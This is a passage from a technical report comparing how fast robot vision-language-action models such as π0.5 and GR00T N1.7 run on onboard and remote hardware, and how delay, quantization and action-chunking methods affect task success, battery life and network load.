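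Most models cannot yet run at these speeds. Of the 18 in the benchmark, only π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 have fused 4-bit software, and it runs only on the Nvidia computer. Compiling was the only option on the AMD computer, where the two models then took 347 and 258 milliseconds. Models that produce one token at a time remain slow even with fusion. FlashRT's developer reports 8.1 milliseconds per token for π0-FAST on Thor, and at that rate VLA-0's 208 tokens would take 1.7 seconds.

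### What the speed-ups do to the actions

A speedup is useful only if the robot still moves correctly. *VLA-HWBench* compared the actions before and after each change on 11 frames, using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. With 8-bit numbers, the similarity to the 16-bit actions never fell below 0.998. With some 4-bit numbers, the median similarity for π0.5 was still 0.998, but the lowest was 0.934.

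Compiling changed the model's behaviour the most, even though it is not supposed to change it. Two compiled runs of the same π0.5 model on Thor produced actions that differed by up to 2.0, enough to turn a command to open the gripper into a command to close it.

A robot model can fail even when its actions closely match the original model's, and it can succeed with quite different actions. *vla.cpp* tested this with GR00T N1.7 on simple simulated tasks. With 4-bit weights, successes fell from 196 to 190 out of 200 episodes, but this may be chance, because a version that also had a 4-bit vision encoder succeeded in 195. An 8-bit version succeeded in 197. Using one denoising step instead of four changed the actions far more than quantization did, yet the model succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes, compared with 98 with four steps. This is evidence against Zhou and colleagues' view that every denoising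 step matters, at least for easy tasks.

A much smaller change, calculating the positions of image patches at a slightly different precision, seriously impaired SmolVLA. Its vision encoder rounds each position to a whole number, and the change made some positions round to the next number instead. The resulting errors were large enough to reverse gripper commands. On one task, the model succeeded in 2 of 10 episodes, and in 9 of 10 after the developers matched the original precision.

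Nvidia reports no measurable loss of task success for its own 4-bit version of GR00T N1.7. The independent results are consistent with that, but the models succeed so often on these tasks that a small loss would be hard to detect.

### Why published timings of one model disagree

Published times for π0.5 on Thor differ by a factor of nine. The independent figures below come from *VLA-HWBench*, and Nvidia's come from Jetson AI Lab's *OpenPi π₀.₅ on Jetson Thor*.

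| Tester | Software | Number format | Workload | Time per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | As released | 32-bit and 16-bit | 3 images, 50 actions | 405 ms |
| Independent | As released | 32-bit and 16-bit | 2 images, 10 actions | 318 ms |
| Independent | Compiled | 32-bit and 16-bit | 3 images, 50 actions | 157 ms |
| Nvidia (vendor) | Compiled | 16-bit | 10 actions | 132 ms |
| Independent | Compiled | 32-bit and 16-bit | 2 images, 10 actions | 128 ms |
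| Independent | FlashRT | 16-bit | 2 images, 10 actions | 73 ms |
| Nvidia (vendor) | TensorRT | 8-bit | 10 actions | 54 ms |
| Nvidia (vendor) | TensorRT | 8-bit and 4-bit | 10 actions | 49 ms |
| Independent | FlashRT | 8-bit and 4-bit | 2 images, 10 actions | 44 ms |

Software makes the biggest difference. For the same two images and ten actions, compiling and fused kernels cut the time from 318 to 73 milliseconds, a factor of 4.4. Using 8-bit or 4-bit numbers cuts it by a further factor of 1.6.

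The number of images also affects speed. LIBERO's robot has only two cameras, but π0.5 has room for three images, and the released software processes the empty third slot as if it held a picture. Removing that slot accounts for almost all of the 87-millisecond difference between the first two rows. The shorter action chunk has very little effect, which is expected if the chip spends each denoising step fetching weights. In FlashRT's 16-bit version, each image adds 12.6 milliseconds, so a robot with three cameras would need about 86 milliseconds instead of 73.

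Tests also differ in how many tokens they set aside for the instruction. The released software in *VLA-HWBench* pads every instruction for π0.5 to 200 tokens and Nvidia's version uses 208, while Intel used 64 when it compared one of its processors with Orin and Thor. Power settings and software versions also affect measured speed. Nvidia ran Thor in its maximum-power mode, which may be impractical on a small battery. It also found that a system software update made its unoptimized versions of GR00T N1.7 about 13% faster.

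Nvidia sells Thor and has an interest in good results, but its figures are close to the independent ones. Nvidia reports that optimization cut GR00T N1.7's time per call from 126 to 40 milliseconds with one camera, and *VLA-HWBench* found a cut from 119 to 46 with two. Benchmark conditions can still differ from ordinary use. When Nvidia ran whole recorded robot movements through the unoptimized model, each call took 214 milliseconds instead of 126.

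For the older π0, *EagleVLA* reports 448 milliseconds on Thor, while FlashRT's developer reports 46. A figure such as 448 or 405 milliseconds is therefore poor evidence that Thor is too slow for these models, though it is better evidence of the speed a robotics team will get from the published software without modifying it.

### Smaller computers and smaller models

Many robots carry a computer less powerful than Thor. *vla.cpp* is a program that runs eleven robot models on many kinds of chip, and its developers timed several of them on the older Jetson Orin. On the larger AGX Orin, a call to GR00T N1.7 took about 0.43 seconds and a call to π0 about 0.89 seconds, including image preparation and communication between programs. On the smaller Orin Nano, with 8 GB of memory, GR00T N1.7 did not fit and π0 took almost two seconds. On a laptop processor working without a graphics chip, a call took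 between 2.1 and 9 seconds, depending on the model.

The same study shows why a smaller file does not always mean a faster model. Every main weight in BitVLA is −1, 0 or 1, so the developers could pack the model into 1.34 GB instead of 5.6 GB. Packing did not make it faster, because the chip still did the arithmetic in the old way. A new kernel that used the chip's matrix units then cut each call on the AGX Orin from about 3.3 seconds to 0.8. On the Orin Nano, BitVLA completed all 200 simulated episodes, but each call took about 2.8 seconds.

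Qualcomm's Dragonwing IQ-9075 robot board has a different memory problem. It has two neural processing units (NPUs), which are processors designed for neural networks. Mouro (2026), writing for Qualcomm, describes running π0.5 on the board. A single NPU could not hold the whole 2.9 GB compressed model, and swapping parts in and out took 2.3 of the 3.3 seconds per call. Splitting the model across both NPUs, with the slowest parts on the faster one, cut the time to 1.11–1.15 seconds for 50 actions.

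Qualcomm describes this as more than four times faster than real time, because 50 actions last five seconds at ten actions a second. But in Mouro's simulated tasks, the arm carried out only ten actions, or one second of motion, before the model was called again. The model completed 86 of 100 episodes, but the simulation paused during each calculation. A real arm with the same settings would stop for more than a second after every second of movement.

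Other developers start with a much smaller model. In *LiteVLA-Edge*, Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a 4-bit model with 256 million parameters on a Jetson Orin in 150.5 milliseconds per call. The time varied very little between calls, with a standard deviation of 0.13 milliseconds, which is an advantage over a wireless link. But the model produces at most 12 tokens per call, enough for a command to drive and turn a mobile robot, and the researchers did not measure whether the robot completed any tasks. It is also unclear which computer they used, since the AGX Orin is listed in the text and the Orin NX in the results table. On an AGX Orin, reading the weights 12 times would take less than 10 milliseconds, so most of the 150 milliseconds must be spent on other work.

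On 4 December 2026, Multiverse Computing, a company that compresses AI models, released Ash, a version of π0.5 that is about 60% smaller. Ash runs in 40 to 50% less time than the original and uses half the memory, according to the company's announcement, quoted in らぼまる's Japanese news report *Multiverse Computing、Ash公開 エッジPC動作、推論高速化* (2026). EconoTimes' *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board* (2026) adds that both versions of Ash ran on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, where the full-precision original ran out of memory.

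Multiverse also reports that Ash outperforms the original π0.5 in simulation. In one test of nine household tasks, Ash succeeded in 30.8% of attempts and π0.5 in 20.5%, so both failed in more than two-thirds of attempts. The company attributes most of the improvement to extra training data, so the result shows that a much smaller model can do at least as well after further training, not that compression itself makes a model better. All these figures come from the company. The memory barrier was also partly due to software, since PyTorch's own team had already run the original π0.5 on the same small board, using a custom program and different settings.

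## Experiments on how delay affects a robot's success

To test directly whether a shorter delay helps a robot succeed, researchers give it the same task many times with different delays and count the successes. A bench test can only measure the delay itself, such as the 44 or 405 milliseconds a Jetson Thor takes to produce an action chunk. The experiments suggest that a robot can handle stationary objects well with a delay of a few hundred milliseconds, as long as its arm never has to stop and wait. Moving objects usually require a faster reaction, and often a model that can also judge motion.

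### The same handover on three computers

Pohland and colleagues trained π0.5 to control a pair of inexpensive robot arms. One arm had to pick up a tape and pass it to the other, which had to put it in a box, all within 70 seconds. They ran the model on three computers, with 20 trials on each.

| Computer | Time per action chunk | Success | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (datacentre) | About 60 ms | 80% | About 34 s |
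| Jetson Thor | 144 ms | 80% | About 34 s |
| Jetson Orin | 440 ms | 30% | About 42 s |

Pohland and colleagues attribute the Orin's failures to an empty queue. The robot stores its upcoming actions in a queue and carries them out in order while the computer works out the next chunk. At 30 actions a second, for example, ten stored actions last 333 milliseconds. A calculation that takes 60 or 144 milliseconds finishes in time, but one that takes 440 leaves the arm without instructions for about 107 milliseconds. The arm stops, then jerks into motion when the new actions arrive. The failures happened while the arms were picking up the tape or passing it across, when an error of a few centimetres could make them drop or miss it.

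This explanation seems incomplete. Each chunk had 50 actions and the robot was set to use 20 of them, which should have left 30 to cover the wait, or one second's worth at 30 actions a second. The Orin may sometimes have taken much longer than its average, or the software may have discarded usable actions. Better settings might therefore have raised the 30%.

Twenty trials are enough to distinguish an 80% success rate from a 30% one. If the two computers were equally good, a gap that wide would occur by chance in fewer than one in 200 such comparisons. But 20 trials cannot show that Thor is as good as the A100, since their true success rates could still differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction. When Pohland and colleagues added network delay in another test, success fell from 80% to 70%, a difference of two trials. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would take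 about 290 trials per condition.

Occasional long delays can also make a robot fail, even when they barely change the average delay. In the same study, a small wheeled robot had to avoid an obstacle that it could see only after turning a corner. It succeeded every time with a Thor or an Orin, but in only 70% of runs with the smaller Orin Nano. The average time to update the robot's map was about the same on all three computers, but on the Nano some updates took up to half a second.

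### Old images and slow reactions

Even if the arm never stops, each action is based on an image that is out of date by the time the robot moves. An object moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 3 centimetres during the A100's 60-millisecond delay, 7 during Thor's 144 and 22 during the Orin's 440. Later actions in a chunk rely on even older information. At 30 actions a second, the twentieth comes more than 0.6 seconds after the first, by which time the object has moved another 32 centimetres.

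A faster computer doesn't fully solve this problem. *Towards Generalizable Robotic Manipulation in Dynamic Environments* (2026) notes that most VLAs process only one moment at a time, because processing several frames requires too much computing. A single image of a rolling ball doesn't show the ball's direction, so a model that gets only that image has to aim at where the ball was, even if it computes very quickly.

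The robot's reaction time also depends on when something happens. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, worked out the average delay between a sudden event and the robot's response. L is the time from sending an observation to receiving actions, and E is how long the robot executes each chunk before switching to the next:

Stopping to compute: average reaction time = 1.5 × L + 0.5 × E

Computing while moving: average reaction time = L + 0.5 × E

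The average is midway between the best case, L, when the event happens just before the camera takes its picture, and the worst case described earlier, when it happens just after.

Computing while moving therefore shortens the average reaction time by only half of L. In the earlier example of π0 over Wi-Fi, where L is 86 milliseconds and E is 500, the average falls from 379 to 336 milliseconds, which is barely noticeable. Switching chunks every 100 milliseconds instead of every 500 reduces it to 136. A robot that stopped to compute could also switch that often, with an average reaction time of 179 milliseconds, but it would stand still for almost half the time. Asynchronous inference improves reaction speed mainly by letting the robot use new images often without constant pauses.

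Published speed-ups can obscure this distinction. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that its asynchronous method cuts π0.5's worst-case reaction time on an H100 datacentre card from 546 to 46 milliseconds, or 11.8 times. But 500 of those 546 milliseconds come from executing a long chunk without looking. If the robot that stopped to compute also executed only 23 milliseconds of motion at a time, the length of one calculation, its worst case would be about 70 milliseconds, and the asynchronous method would cut that by 1.5 times.

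### Joining one chunk to the next

The simplest form of asynchronous inference switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, show how this can fail, using the example of an arm that has to get past an obstacle. The current chunk takes the arm over the obstacle. While the arm is rising, the model computes a new chunk from a slightly earlier image, and this one goes underneath. Either path would work, but switching between them halfway makes the arm lurch. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) adds that such a jump can take the robot into motions unlike those in its training data, and the model is less reliable on unfamiliar motions. Averaging the two chunks doesn't help much, because the average of "over" and "under" can lead straight into the obstacle.

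**Real-time chunking**, Physical Intelligence's remedy described earlier, fixes the actions that the robot will already have carried out. It also pulls later actions towards the old chunk where the two overlap. Suppose a chunk has 16 actions, a calculation takes four steps and the robot uses five actions from each chunk:

1. The first four actions, which are fixed, have a weight of 1.
2. The next seven also exist in the old chunk, but the robot can still change them. Their weights fall gradually towards 0, so the new image has more influence on the later actions.
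3. The last five lie beyond the end of the old chunk. They have a weight of 0, and the model generates them freely.

The software applies these weights in every denoising step. It estimates what the finished chunk will look like, measures how far this differs from the old actions, and adds a correction g to the one that the network computes:

A(new) = A(old) + (1/n) × (v + g)

Here n is the number of denoising steps and v is the network's usual correction. Calculating g means working backwards through the network, which raised the model's running time from 76 to 97 milliseconds in tests by Black and colleagues.

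The researchers tested the method on six two-armed tasks, including folding shirts, plugging in network cables and lighting a candle with a match. They used the same remote computer throughout and added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds. This isolates the effect of delay better than the tape handover, in which the computer and its software also changed. The experiment took 480 trials and 28 hours of robot time. They measured throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time taken.

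With real-time chunking, throughput did not fall even when the total delay exceeded 300 milliseconds. When the robot stopped to compute, throughput fell steadily as the delay grew. At the longer delays, the versions that averaged overlapping chunks shook the arms so badly that the robot's protective stop triggered.

However, the robot that stopped to compute often reached a similar final score. It made more mistakes, but most tasks let it try again. Real-time chunking made the biggest difference to the final score in lighting a candle, which needs precision and allows no second attempt, and in making a bed, the hardest task overall.

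A later version does the extra work during training. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) pick a random delay for each training example, give the model the correct actions for that period, and train it to produce only the rest. The model learns to continue a movement already under way, so the robot's computer no longer has to calculate g. When a robot built cardboard boxes and made espresso with a model on a remote server, the total delay was 108 milliseconds, compared with 135 for the original method, and success and speed were about the same. In simulation, the new version did better at longer delays, but developers have to decide in advance which delays to train for.

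### Predicting the robot and the scene

Real-time chunking makes the movement continuous, but the model still plans from an old picture and an old arm position. VLASH corrects the arm position. If the arm is at s₁ when the calculation starts and will carry out actions a₁ and a₂ before it ends, the software computes

s₃ = s₁ + a₁ + a₂

and gives the model s₃ instead of s₁. The addition takes almost no time. Tang and colleagues found that existing models pay little attention to the arm position, so they trained π0.5 on pairs that forced it to do so. The same image appeared with several later arm positions, each with different correct actions.

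VLASH helps when the robot moves fast. Lu and colleagues tested it in Kinetix, on 12 simulated tasks that include throwing, catching and balancing. With a delay of four steps, plain asynchronous inference succeeded in 49% of attempts, the original real-time chunking in 61%, its training-time version in 73% and VLASH in 81%. These tests used small networks rather than full VLAs. In a test with a person serving ping-pong balls, a robot controlled by π0.5 on a laptop returned 11 of 20 serves with VLASH and none with plain asynchronous inference or the original real-time chunking.

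VLASH does not predict changes outside the robot. If the arm pushes a cup during the calculation, the model receives the arm's new position but an image of the cup in its old position. *EagleVLA* adds a network of 40 million parameters, about 1% of the whole model's size, to predict how the scene will change. The network receives a compressed version of the language model's description of the scene, along with the actions the robot is about to carry out. It predicts what the description will be when the calculation ends, and the action generator plans from that prediction.

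The table shows π0.5's results on LIBERO's simulated household tasks, averaged over four task sets. The delays are based on a rate of 20 actions a second. Without delay, π0.5 succeeded in 97% of attempts.

| Delay | VLASH | Real-time chunking | EagleVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| 150 ms | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| 250 ms | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| 350 ms | 71% | 92% | 96% |
| 450 ms | 50% | 89% | 96% |

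All three methods work well with a delay of 150 milliseconds, about the same as Thor's in the handover. At 450 milliseconds, close to the Orin's delay, VLASH fails half the time. Its training may partly explain the decline, since Tang and colleagues' own LIBERO tests only included delays of up to three steps, or 150 milliseconds.

EagleVLA's results hardly decline, probably because objects in these simulations rarely move unless the robot moves them. The robot's planned actions are then enough to predict the future scene, which would not be true if, for example, a person took a cup away.

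*EagleVLA* reports a reaction time of 97 milliseconds on an Orin, but a complete call to π0.5 takes 271 milliseconds there, even with the paper's own faster software. The reported time is shorter because the robot skips the vision encoder and language model whenever the small network is confident in its prediction, and runs only the action generator. New images enter through the skipped parts, so the robot is then responding to a predicted scene and cannot notice an unexpected event until the next complete call. The 271-millisecond figure is therefore a better guide to how quickly it can respond to such events, and even that assumes the event happens just before a complete call begins.

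The approach also does well on a real robot when the work has fewer surprises. In *EagleVLA*, a robot used a different VLA, XR-1, to position, fold and store a piece of clothing. On an Orin with plain asynchronous inference, it succeeded in 6, 0 and 5 of 10 attempts at the three steps. EagleVLA's methods raised this to 10, 8 and 9 on the same computer, compared with 10, 7 and 10 on an RTX 4090. Ten trials per step are too few to separate the last two sets of results, but they show that better software let a slow onboard computer do a job it had mostly failed at. The experiment changed the prediction, scheduling and speed of the software together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

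### Grasping objects that move

In *DynamicVLA*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated test in which an arm has to pick up and place household objects moving at up to one metre per second. They trained ten models on the same examples and gave each 1,800 attempts. π0.5 succeeded in 11% of them. Adding real-time chunking left the figure at 11%, and VLASH reached 12%. Their own model, also called DynamicVLA, has only 0.4 billion parameters and succeeded in 47%.

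Speed seems to explain part of the difference. When Xie and colleagues replaced DynamicVLA's vision encoder with a slower one, the time per chunk rose from 226 to 523 milliseconds and success fell from 47% to 29%. The slower encoder may also have represented the objects less accurately, so delay may not account for the whole drop.

They also added delay to the unchanged model. Success stayed the same until the calculation took more than half the duration of a chunk, which is about 0.4 seconds for a 0.8-second chunk. An object moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 20 centimetres in that time. With a longer delay, the robot runs out of queued actions. The slower encoder took 523 milliseconds, which is over this limit, so it may have reduced success mostly by making the arm wait.

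DynamicVLA can probably tolerate old images because it receives several frames at once, so it can estimate an object's speed and direction and aim ahead. It also discards actions whose time has passed. Without this step, the robot carries out actions planned for an earlier moment, and success drops from 47% to 40%. Success is lowest, at 27%, when something disturbs the object or the robot, which the model can't predict from earlier frames.

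The same study gives the clearest evidence that smooth motion and good timing are separate problems. Xie and colleagues replaced the step that discards late actions with real-time chunking. Compared with plain asynchronous inference, this reduced jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, from 165 to 155, but left the success rate at 40%.

A robot can also keep a small part of its model up to date while the rest lags behind. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* tested the split design described earlier on a real arm, with both stationary and moving objects. Each result in the table comes from only 10 trials.

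| Added delay | VLASH: at rest / moving | Split model: at rest / moving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 90% | 100% / 90% |
| 400 ms | 60% / 30% | 90% / 90% |
| 1,000 ms | 0% / 0% | 80% / 70% |

Old images do little harm to the large part of the split model because it mainly identifies the task, which rarely changes within a second. So even when a task involves moving objects, only a small network may need to run fast, rather than the whole model.

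### Table tennis

The robot has little time to observe the path of a ball coming off a person's bat. Lu and colleagues trained π0.5 to return balls using about 14 minutes of recorded play, and tested it on a fast and a slow desktop graphics card. A strong return scored 1 and a weak one 0.5, and the scores below are averages over 15 balls.

| Method | RTX 4090 | RTX 4060 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping to compute | 0 | 0 |
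| Plain asynchronous inference | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Training-time real-time chunking | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| FASTER | 0.80 | 0.47 |

FASTER, the paper's own method, relies on the first actions in a chunk being the easiest to predict. The model finishes the first action in one denoising step instead of ten and sends it to the robot immediately, then refines the later ones while the arm is moving. This cuts the average reaction time from 470 to 372 milliseconds on the RTX 4060 and from 130 to 112 milliseconds on the RTX 4090.

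The comparison between the two graphics cards is the best evidence here that a faster computer can make a robot more successful. With the same model and method, reducing the average reaction time from 372 to 112 milliseconds raised the score from 0.47 to 0.80. A ball moving at three metres per second travels 1.1 metres in 372 milliseconds and 34 centimetres in 112. FASTER's advantage over training-time real-time chunking on the RTX 4090 is less certain, because their reaction times differ by only 18 milliseconds and 15 balls are too few to rule out luck.

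The same researchers also had the robot put drinks in a basket and fold towels. In these tasks it executed more than 40 actions from each chunk, so it used a new image only about every 1.5 seconds. The robot scored about 0.95 at picking up drinks with each of the asynchronous methods, compared with 0.88 when it stopped to compute. With towels, it scored 0.96 using FASTER and 0.79 when it stopped to compute, but over only ten trials. It finished folding a towel about four seconds sooner without the pauses. Faster reactions are very unlikely to explain this, because the robot used new images so rarely.

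### How much speed is enough

When objects are at rest, the main requirement is that the robot's queue of actions never runs out. Real-time chunking works as long as the calculation takes no more than half the length of a chunk, so the limit is half a second for a chunk of 50 actions at 50 a second. A Thor running π0.5 with the published software takes 405 milliseconds, just under the limit, and with optimized software it is well under. An Orin takes 1.4 seconds with the published software, far over the limit, but is under it with EagleVLA's software. A faster chip would add little to such tasks for a model of this size. This applies to arms that can safely hold their position, not to racing drones or walking robots.

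How quickly a model must respond to grasp a moving object depends on whether it can estimate the object's motion. If a gripper can be off by 2 centimetres and the object moves at 0.5 metres per second, a model that treats the object as stationary must respond within 40 milliseconds. Even the fastest measured version of π0.5 on Thor, at 44 milliseconds, is slightly too slow. A model that estimates the object's speed to within 10% has 400 milliseconds, because the gripper misses only by the distance that the error in the speed estimate adds up to over the delay. Teaching a model to follow motion may therefore improve conveyor work more than a chip that is several times faster. However, training examples are hard to record. Xie and colleagues had to generate theirs automatically because people reacted too slowly to guide the robot to fast-moving objects.

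Speed matters most when events are unpredictable, as in ball games or when someone bumps the robot. The table tennis results suggest that an average reaction time of about 110 milliseconds is enough for gentle play and that 370 milliseconds is too slow to be reliable. With optimized 16-bit software and three cameras, a Thor would need about 86 milliseconds to run π0.5, close to the 80 milliseconds that Lu and colleagues measured on the RTX 4090. An onboard computer should therefore be fast enough for similar play, although both table tennis experiments used desktop or laptop cards. The arm also has to move fast enough. Tang and colleagues got their 11 returns only after merging every two actions into one, which made the arm move twice as fast as in its training examples.

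## Measured trade-offs between computing on the robot and over a network

Even when a robot's own computer is fast enough for a task, a remote computer may do the job better or make the battery last longer. Pohland and colleagues measured both arrangements on the two arms that passed each other the tape, a small wheeled robot, and the Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with a gripper. Their remote computers were a DGX Spark workstation and a small server nearby, and an A100 in a Microsoft datacentre. Microsoft rents out datacentre computers, so it has an interest in the researchers' conclusion that onboard processors are inadequate, but they also report several ways a network makes robots worse.

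### Memory for everything a robot runs

A robot that collects dirty dishes needs a VLA as well as software to map the rooms, recognise objects, plan a route and avoid obstacles. Pohland and colleagues found that all this software, together with the operating system, takes up about 50 GB of memory. That fits in the 128 GB of a Jetson Thor but not in the 32 GB of their Jetson Orin, where loading each model only when the robot needs it would cause delays of many seconds.

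The VLA uses a small part of the total memory. On the A100, π0.5 used 7.9 GB, and the five neural networks the researchers measured there used about 23 GB together. The rest of the total is presumably the operating system, ordinary programs and working data, so developers might be able to fit a similar set of abilities into 32 GB.

Mapping also runs more slowly on the robot. Processing 30 seconds of video into a map of labelled objects took 59% longer on Thor than on the A100, and almost five times as long on the Orin. When the Stretch 3 checked whether a door was open, it took 312 seconds with the A100, 360 with Thor and 511 with the Orin. The 48 seconds that Thor added to this task would be a nuisance, but a delay of that size would rarely make the robot useless.

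World action models are much harder to run on the robot. Nvidia's DreamZero, which has 14 billion parameters, needs more than 120 GB of memory and took 19.3 seconds per call on Thor and 6.2 seconds on the A100. Chiam and colleagues report that two GB200s, which are newer datacentre processors, run it about seven times a second.

### What a little network delay does

Network delay cut success in the tape handover from 80% to 70% when π0.5 ran on the DGX Spark. The added delay was random, averaging 10 milliseconds in each direction with a standard deviation of 15. Replacing the Spark with the faster A100 brought success back to 80%. Pohland and colleagues' explanation is that faster computing can make up for time lost on the network.

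That is sensible, but the drop was only two attempts. Physical Intelligence's robots, using the same chunking method, worked just as fast with 200 milliseconds of added delay. Either the drop was due to chance, or variation in the delay did more harm than the length of the delay.

The evidence from the wheeled robot is slightly stronger. Its success rate in avoiding a hidden obstacle fell from 100% to 80% with the same added delay. If delay made no difference, a gap that wide would still appear in about one in ten such comparisons.

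Delays on a shared network can be much more variable. The researchers recorded the Stretch 3's traffic, about 50 megabits per second (Mbps), and replayed it from several devices on one Wi-Fi network. For another device that was sending almost nothing, the average round-trip time rose to nearly 25 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of up to 50 milliseconds. They had configured the network for low delay and made sure that no neighbouring networks interfered, conditions that Wi-Fi in a block of flats lacks.

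### How much video a robot has to send

Three cameras recording 640-by-480-pixel images 30 times a second produce about 660 Mbps of raw video. Lossless compression, which preserves every pixel, reduced this to about 100 Mbps in the handover test. At that rate, a few tens of robots could use up a wireless network's capacity.

Ordinary video compression brought the stream down to 12 or 6.5 Mbps, depending on the quality setting, but it also reduced accuracy by up to nearly 20% across the handover and mapping tasks. For mapping, Pohland and colleagues counted how many of 59 objects the robot still recognised when they reduced the resolution or frame rate.

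| Resolution | Frames per second | Bandwidth | Objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 × 480 | 15 | 20.3 Mbps | 59 (the reference) |
| 640 × 480 | 10 | 13.7 Mbps | 54 |
| 640 × 480 | 5 | 7.2 Mbps | 53 |
| 320 × 240 | 15 | 5.4 Mbps | 50 |
| 160 × 120 | 15 | 1.7 Mbps | 48 |
| 640 × 480 | 1 | 1.8 Mbps | 42 |

On a very poor connection, a robot building a map does better if it sends small images often rather than large ones rarely.

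An arm could be controlled remotely with much less than 100 Mbps. π0.5 shrinks each image to 224 by 224 pixels before using it, and it needs new images only when it computes a new action chunk. If the robot shrank the images itself, three uncompressed images would come to about 3.6 megabits. Five calls a second would then need 18 Mbps, with no loss from video compression. But each set of images would be sent in a burst, which would take 36 milliseconds over a 100 Mbps link and add to the delay of every call.

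### How many robots can share one processor

An onboard computer sits idle while the robot carries out its stored actions, but a remote one can use that time to serve other robots. Pohland and colleagues tried batching several robots' requests on one processor. An A100 took 63 milliseconds to compute an action chunk for one robot and 158 milliseconds for four at once. An onboard Thor takes 144 milliseconds for one robot, so each of the four waits about 10% longer than it would with its own Thor, not counting network delay.

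In the A100 measurements, serving four robots in one batch was only 1.6 times as fast as serving them in turn. Chiam and colleagues write that the throughput of models like π0 rises almost in proportion to the number of robots, because the processor can fetch the weights once for all of them. The measured gain was smaller probably because one robot's images already give the language model hundreds of tokens, enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. If so, sharing the weights would speed up mainly the action generator. The image-segmentation network used for mapping gained almost nothing from batching, since a batch of four took about four times as long as a single request on the same A100.

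Taking requests in turn can work better when robots call at different times. Ng, Irwin and colleagues (2026), in *To Offload or Not To Offload*, used queueing theory to work out when a remote computer is faster than a local one. They did not study robots, but their condition applies to them. The remote computer is faster if the time it saves on the calculation exceeds the time lost on the network and in the queue. For a server that handles one request at a time, their formula for the average wait in the queue is

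wait = ½ × (1 ÷ (μ − λ) − 1 ÷ μ)

where μ is the number of requests per second that the server can process and λ is the number that arrive.

An A100 that takes 63 milliseconds per request can process 15.8 requests a second. A robot that carries out 30 actions a second and uses 20 from each chunk makes 1.5 requests a second. The A100 does the calculation 81 milliseconds faster than a Thor.

| Robots sharing the A100 | Average wait in the queue | Left over for the network |
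|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 ms | 78 ms |
| 4 | 19 ms | 62 ms |
| 7 | 63 ms | 18 ms |
| 8 | 100 ms | None |

With four robots, the A100 is faster than individual Thors over any decent local connection, but with eight it is slower even with no network delay. These are averages for requests that arrive at random, and some robots will wait much longer.

The result also depends on the software. Optimized programs run π0.5 on Thor in well under 100 milliseconds, which would eliminate most or all of the A100's advantage unless the A100 also ran optimized software. An Orin that takes 440 milliseconds leaves 377 milliseconds for the network and the queue, so almost any working connection to a fast server would be quicker for older robots.

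Chiam and colleagues tested how many robots controlled by DreamZero could share one B300, a more recent datacentre processor. Each call to the model gives a robot 1.6 seconds of motion, so the next call has to finish within that time. Assuming a network round trip of 10 milliseconds, they found that one B300 could serve seven robots. The slowest 1% of requests took at least 1.16 seconds, and no robot ran out of actions. To reach that speed, they cut the model to a single denoising step without retraining it, and they did not check whether the robots would still complete their tasks.

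Different workloads can slow each other down when they share a processor. When π0.5 and the mapping software both ran on the A100 and took turns under its default settings, π0.5 slowed down by 75%. Letting both run freely at the same time slowed it by 230%, to roughly 210 milliseconds per call. Reserving 90% of the processor for π0.5 reduced the slowdown to 3%, but the mapping software then took 3.6 times as long to process each frame. That may be acceptable, since mapping can usually tolerate delays that controlling an arm can't.

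### Battery life

The Stretch 3 has batteries that hold 216 watt-hours, and its sensors and motors draw about 30 watts. Pohland and colleagues measured how much power each onboard computer used and estimated how long the robot would run:

hours = 216 ÷ (30 + watts used by the computer)

If a remote computer does the work, the robot needs only a Raspberry Pi to send images and receive commands. The Pi draws about 6 watts, which brings the robot's total to about 36 watts, so its 216 watt-hour battery lasts about 6 hours. The researchers report that the robot runs up to 160% longer this way than with onboard computing, so with the heaviest onboard load it would run for about 2.3 hours (6 ÷ 2.6). That implies the onboard computer draws about 64 watts, about twice as much as the rest of the robot.

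Mapping used the most power, more than π0.5. The newer Thor drew only slightly more power than the Orin, so it is the better use of the battery for a robot that has to carry a computer anyway.

Onboard computing also looks worse on the Stretch 3 than it would on a bigger robot, because the Stretch 3's body uses so little power. Chiam and colleagues put a humanoid's battery at about 2,000 watt-hours and its normal consumption at a few hundred watts, including the computer. At 300 watts, the robot would run for 6.7 hours. Replacing a 64-watt computer with a 25-watt board for cameras and wireless would extend this to 7.7 hours, about 15% longer. Saving battery power is therefore a fairly weak reason to move a humanoid's computing off the robot.

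### Wi-Fi in the home

By contrast, the start-up Sunday moved the model for its laundry-folding home robot, Memo, onto the robot itself in July 2026, after Wi-Fi jitter had become a main cause of failure. This is important evidence for the network premise because the problem arose on a working product and concerned the connection's reliability more than its average speed.

It is hard to say how much the move helped. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), which came out the same month, reports that Memo folded 778 of 785 garments in homes it had not seen before. It does not state where the model ran or what caused the seven failures. Even if the model ran remotely and Wi-Fi caused all seven, a perfect connection would have raised the success rate by less than one percentage point.

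A percentage point in the success rate per garment matters more than it sounds, because the robot handles many garments in a session. Memo was tested in 20 households in the autumn, and according to 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, a Chinese news report on the trial, it handled 1,860 garments in 121 sessions, or about 15 per session. At a success rate of 99.1% per garment, and if failures are independent, roughly one session in eight would include a failure. A company that wants people to leave the robot unsupervised therefore has good reason to eliminate even rare network faults.

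A server in the same house might not have solved Sunday's problem, because the robot would still have connected to it over Wi-Fi. A cable would have solved it, but would be impractical because Memo moves around the room and picks clothes up off the floor.

### Privacy and places without coverage

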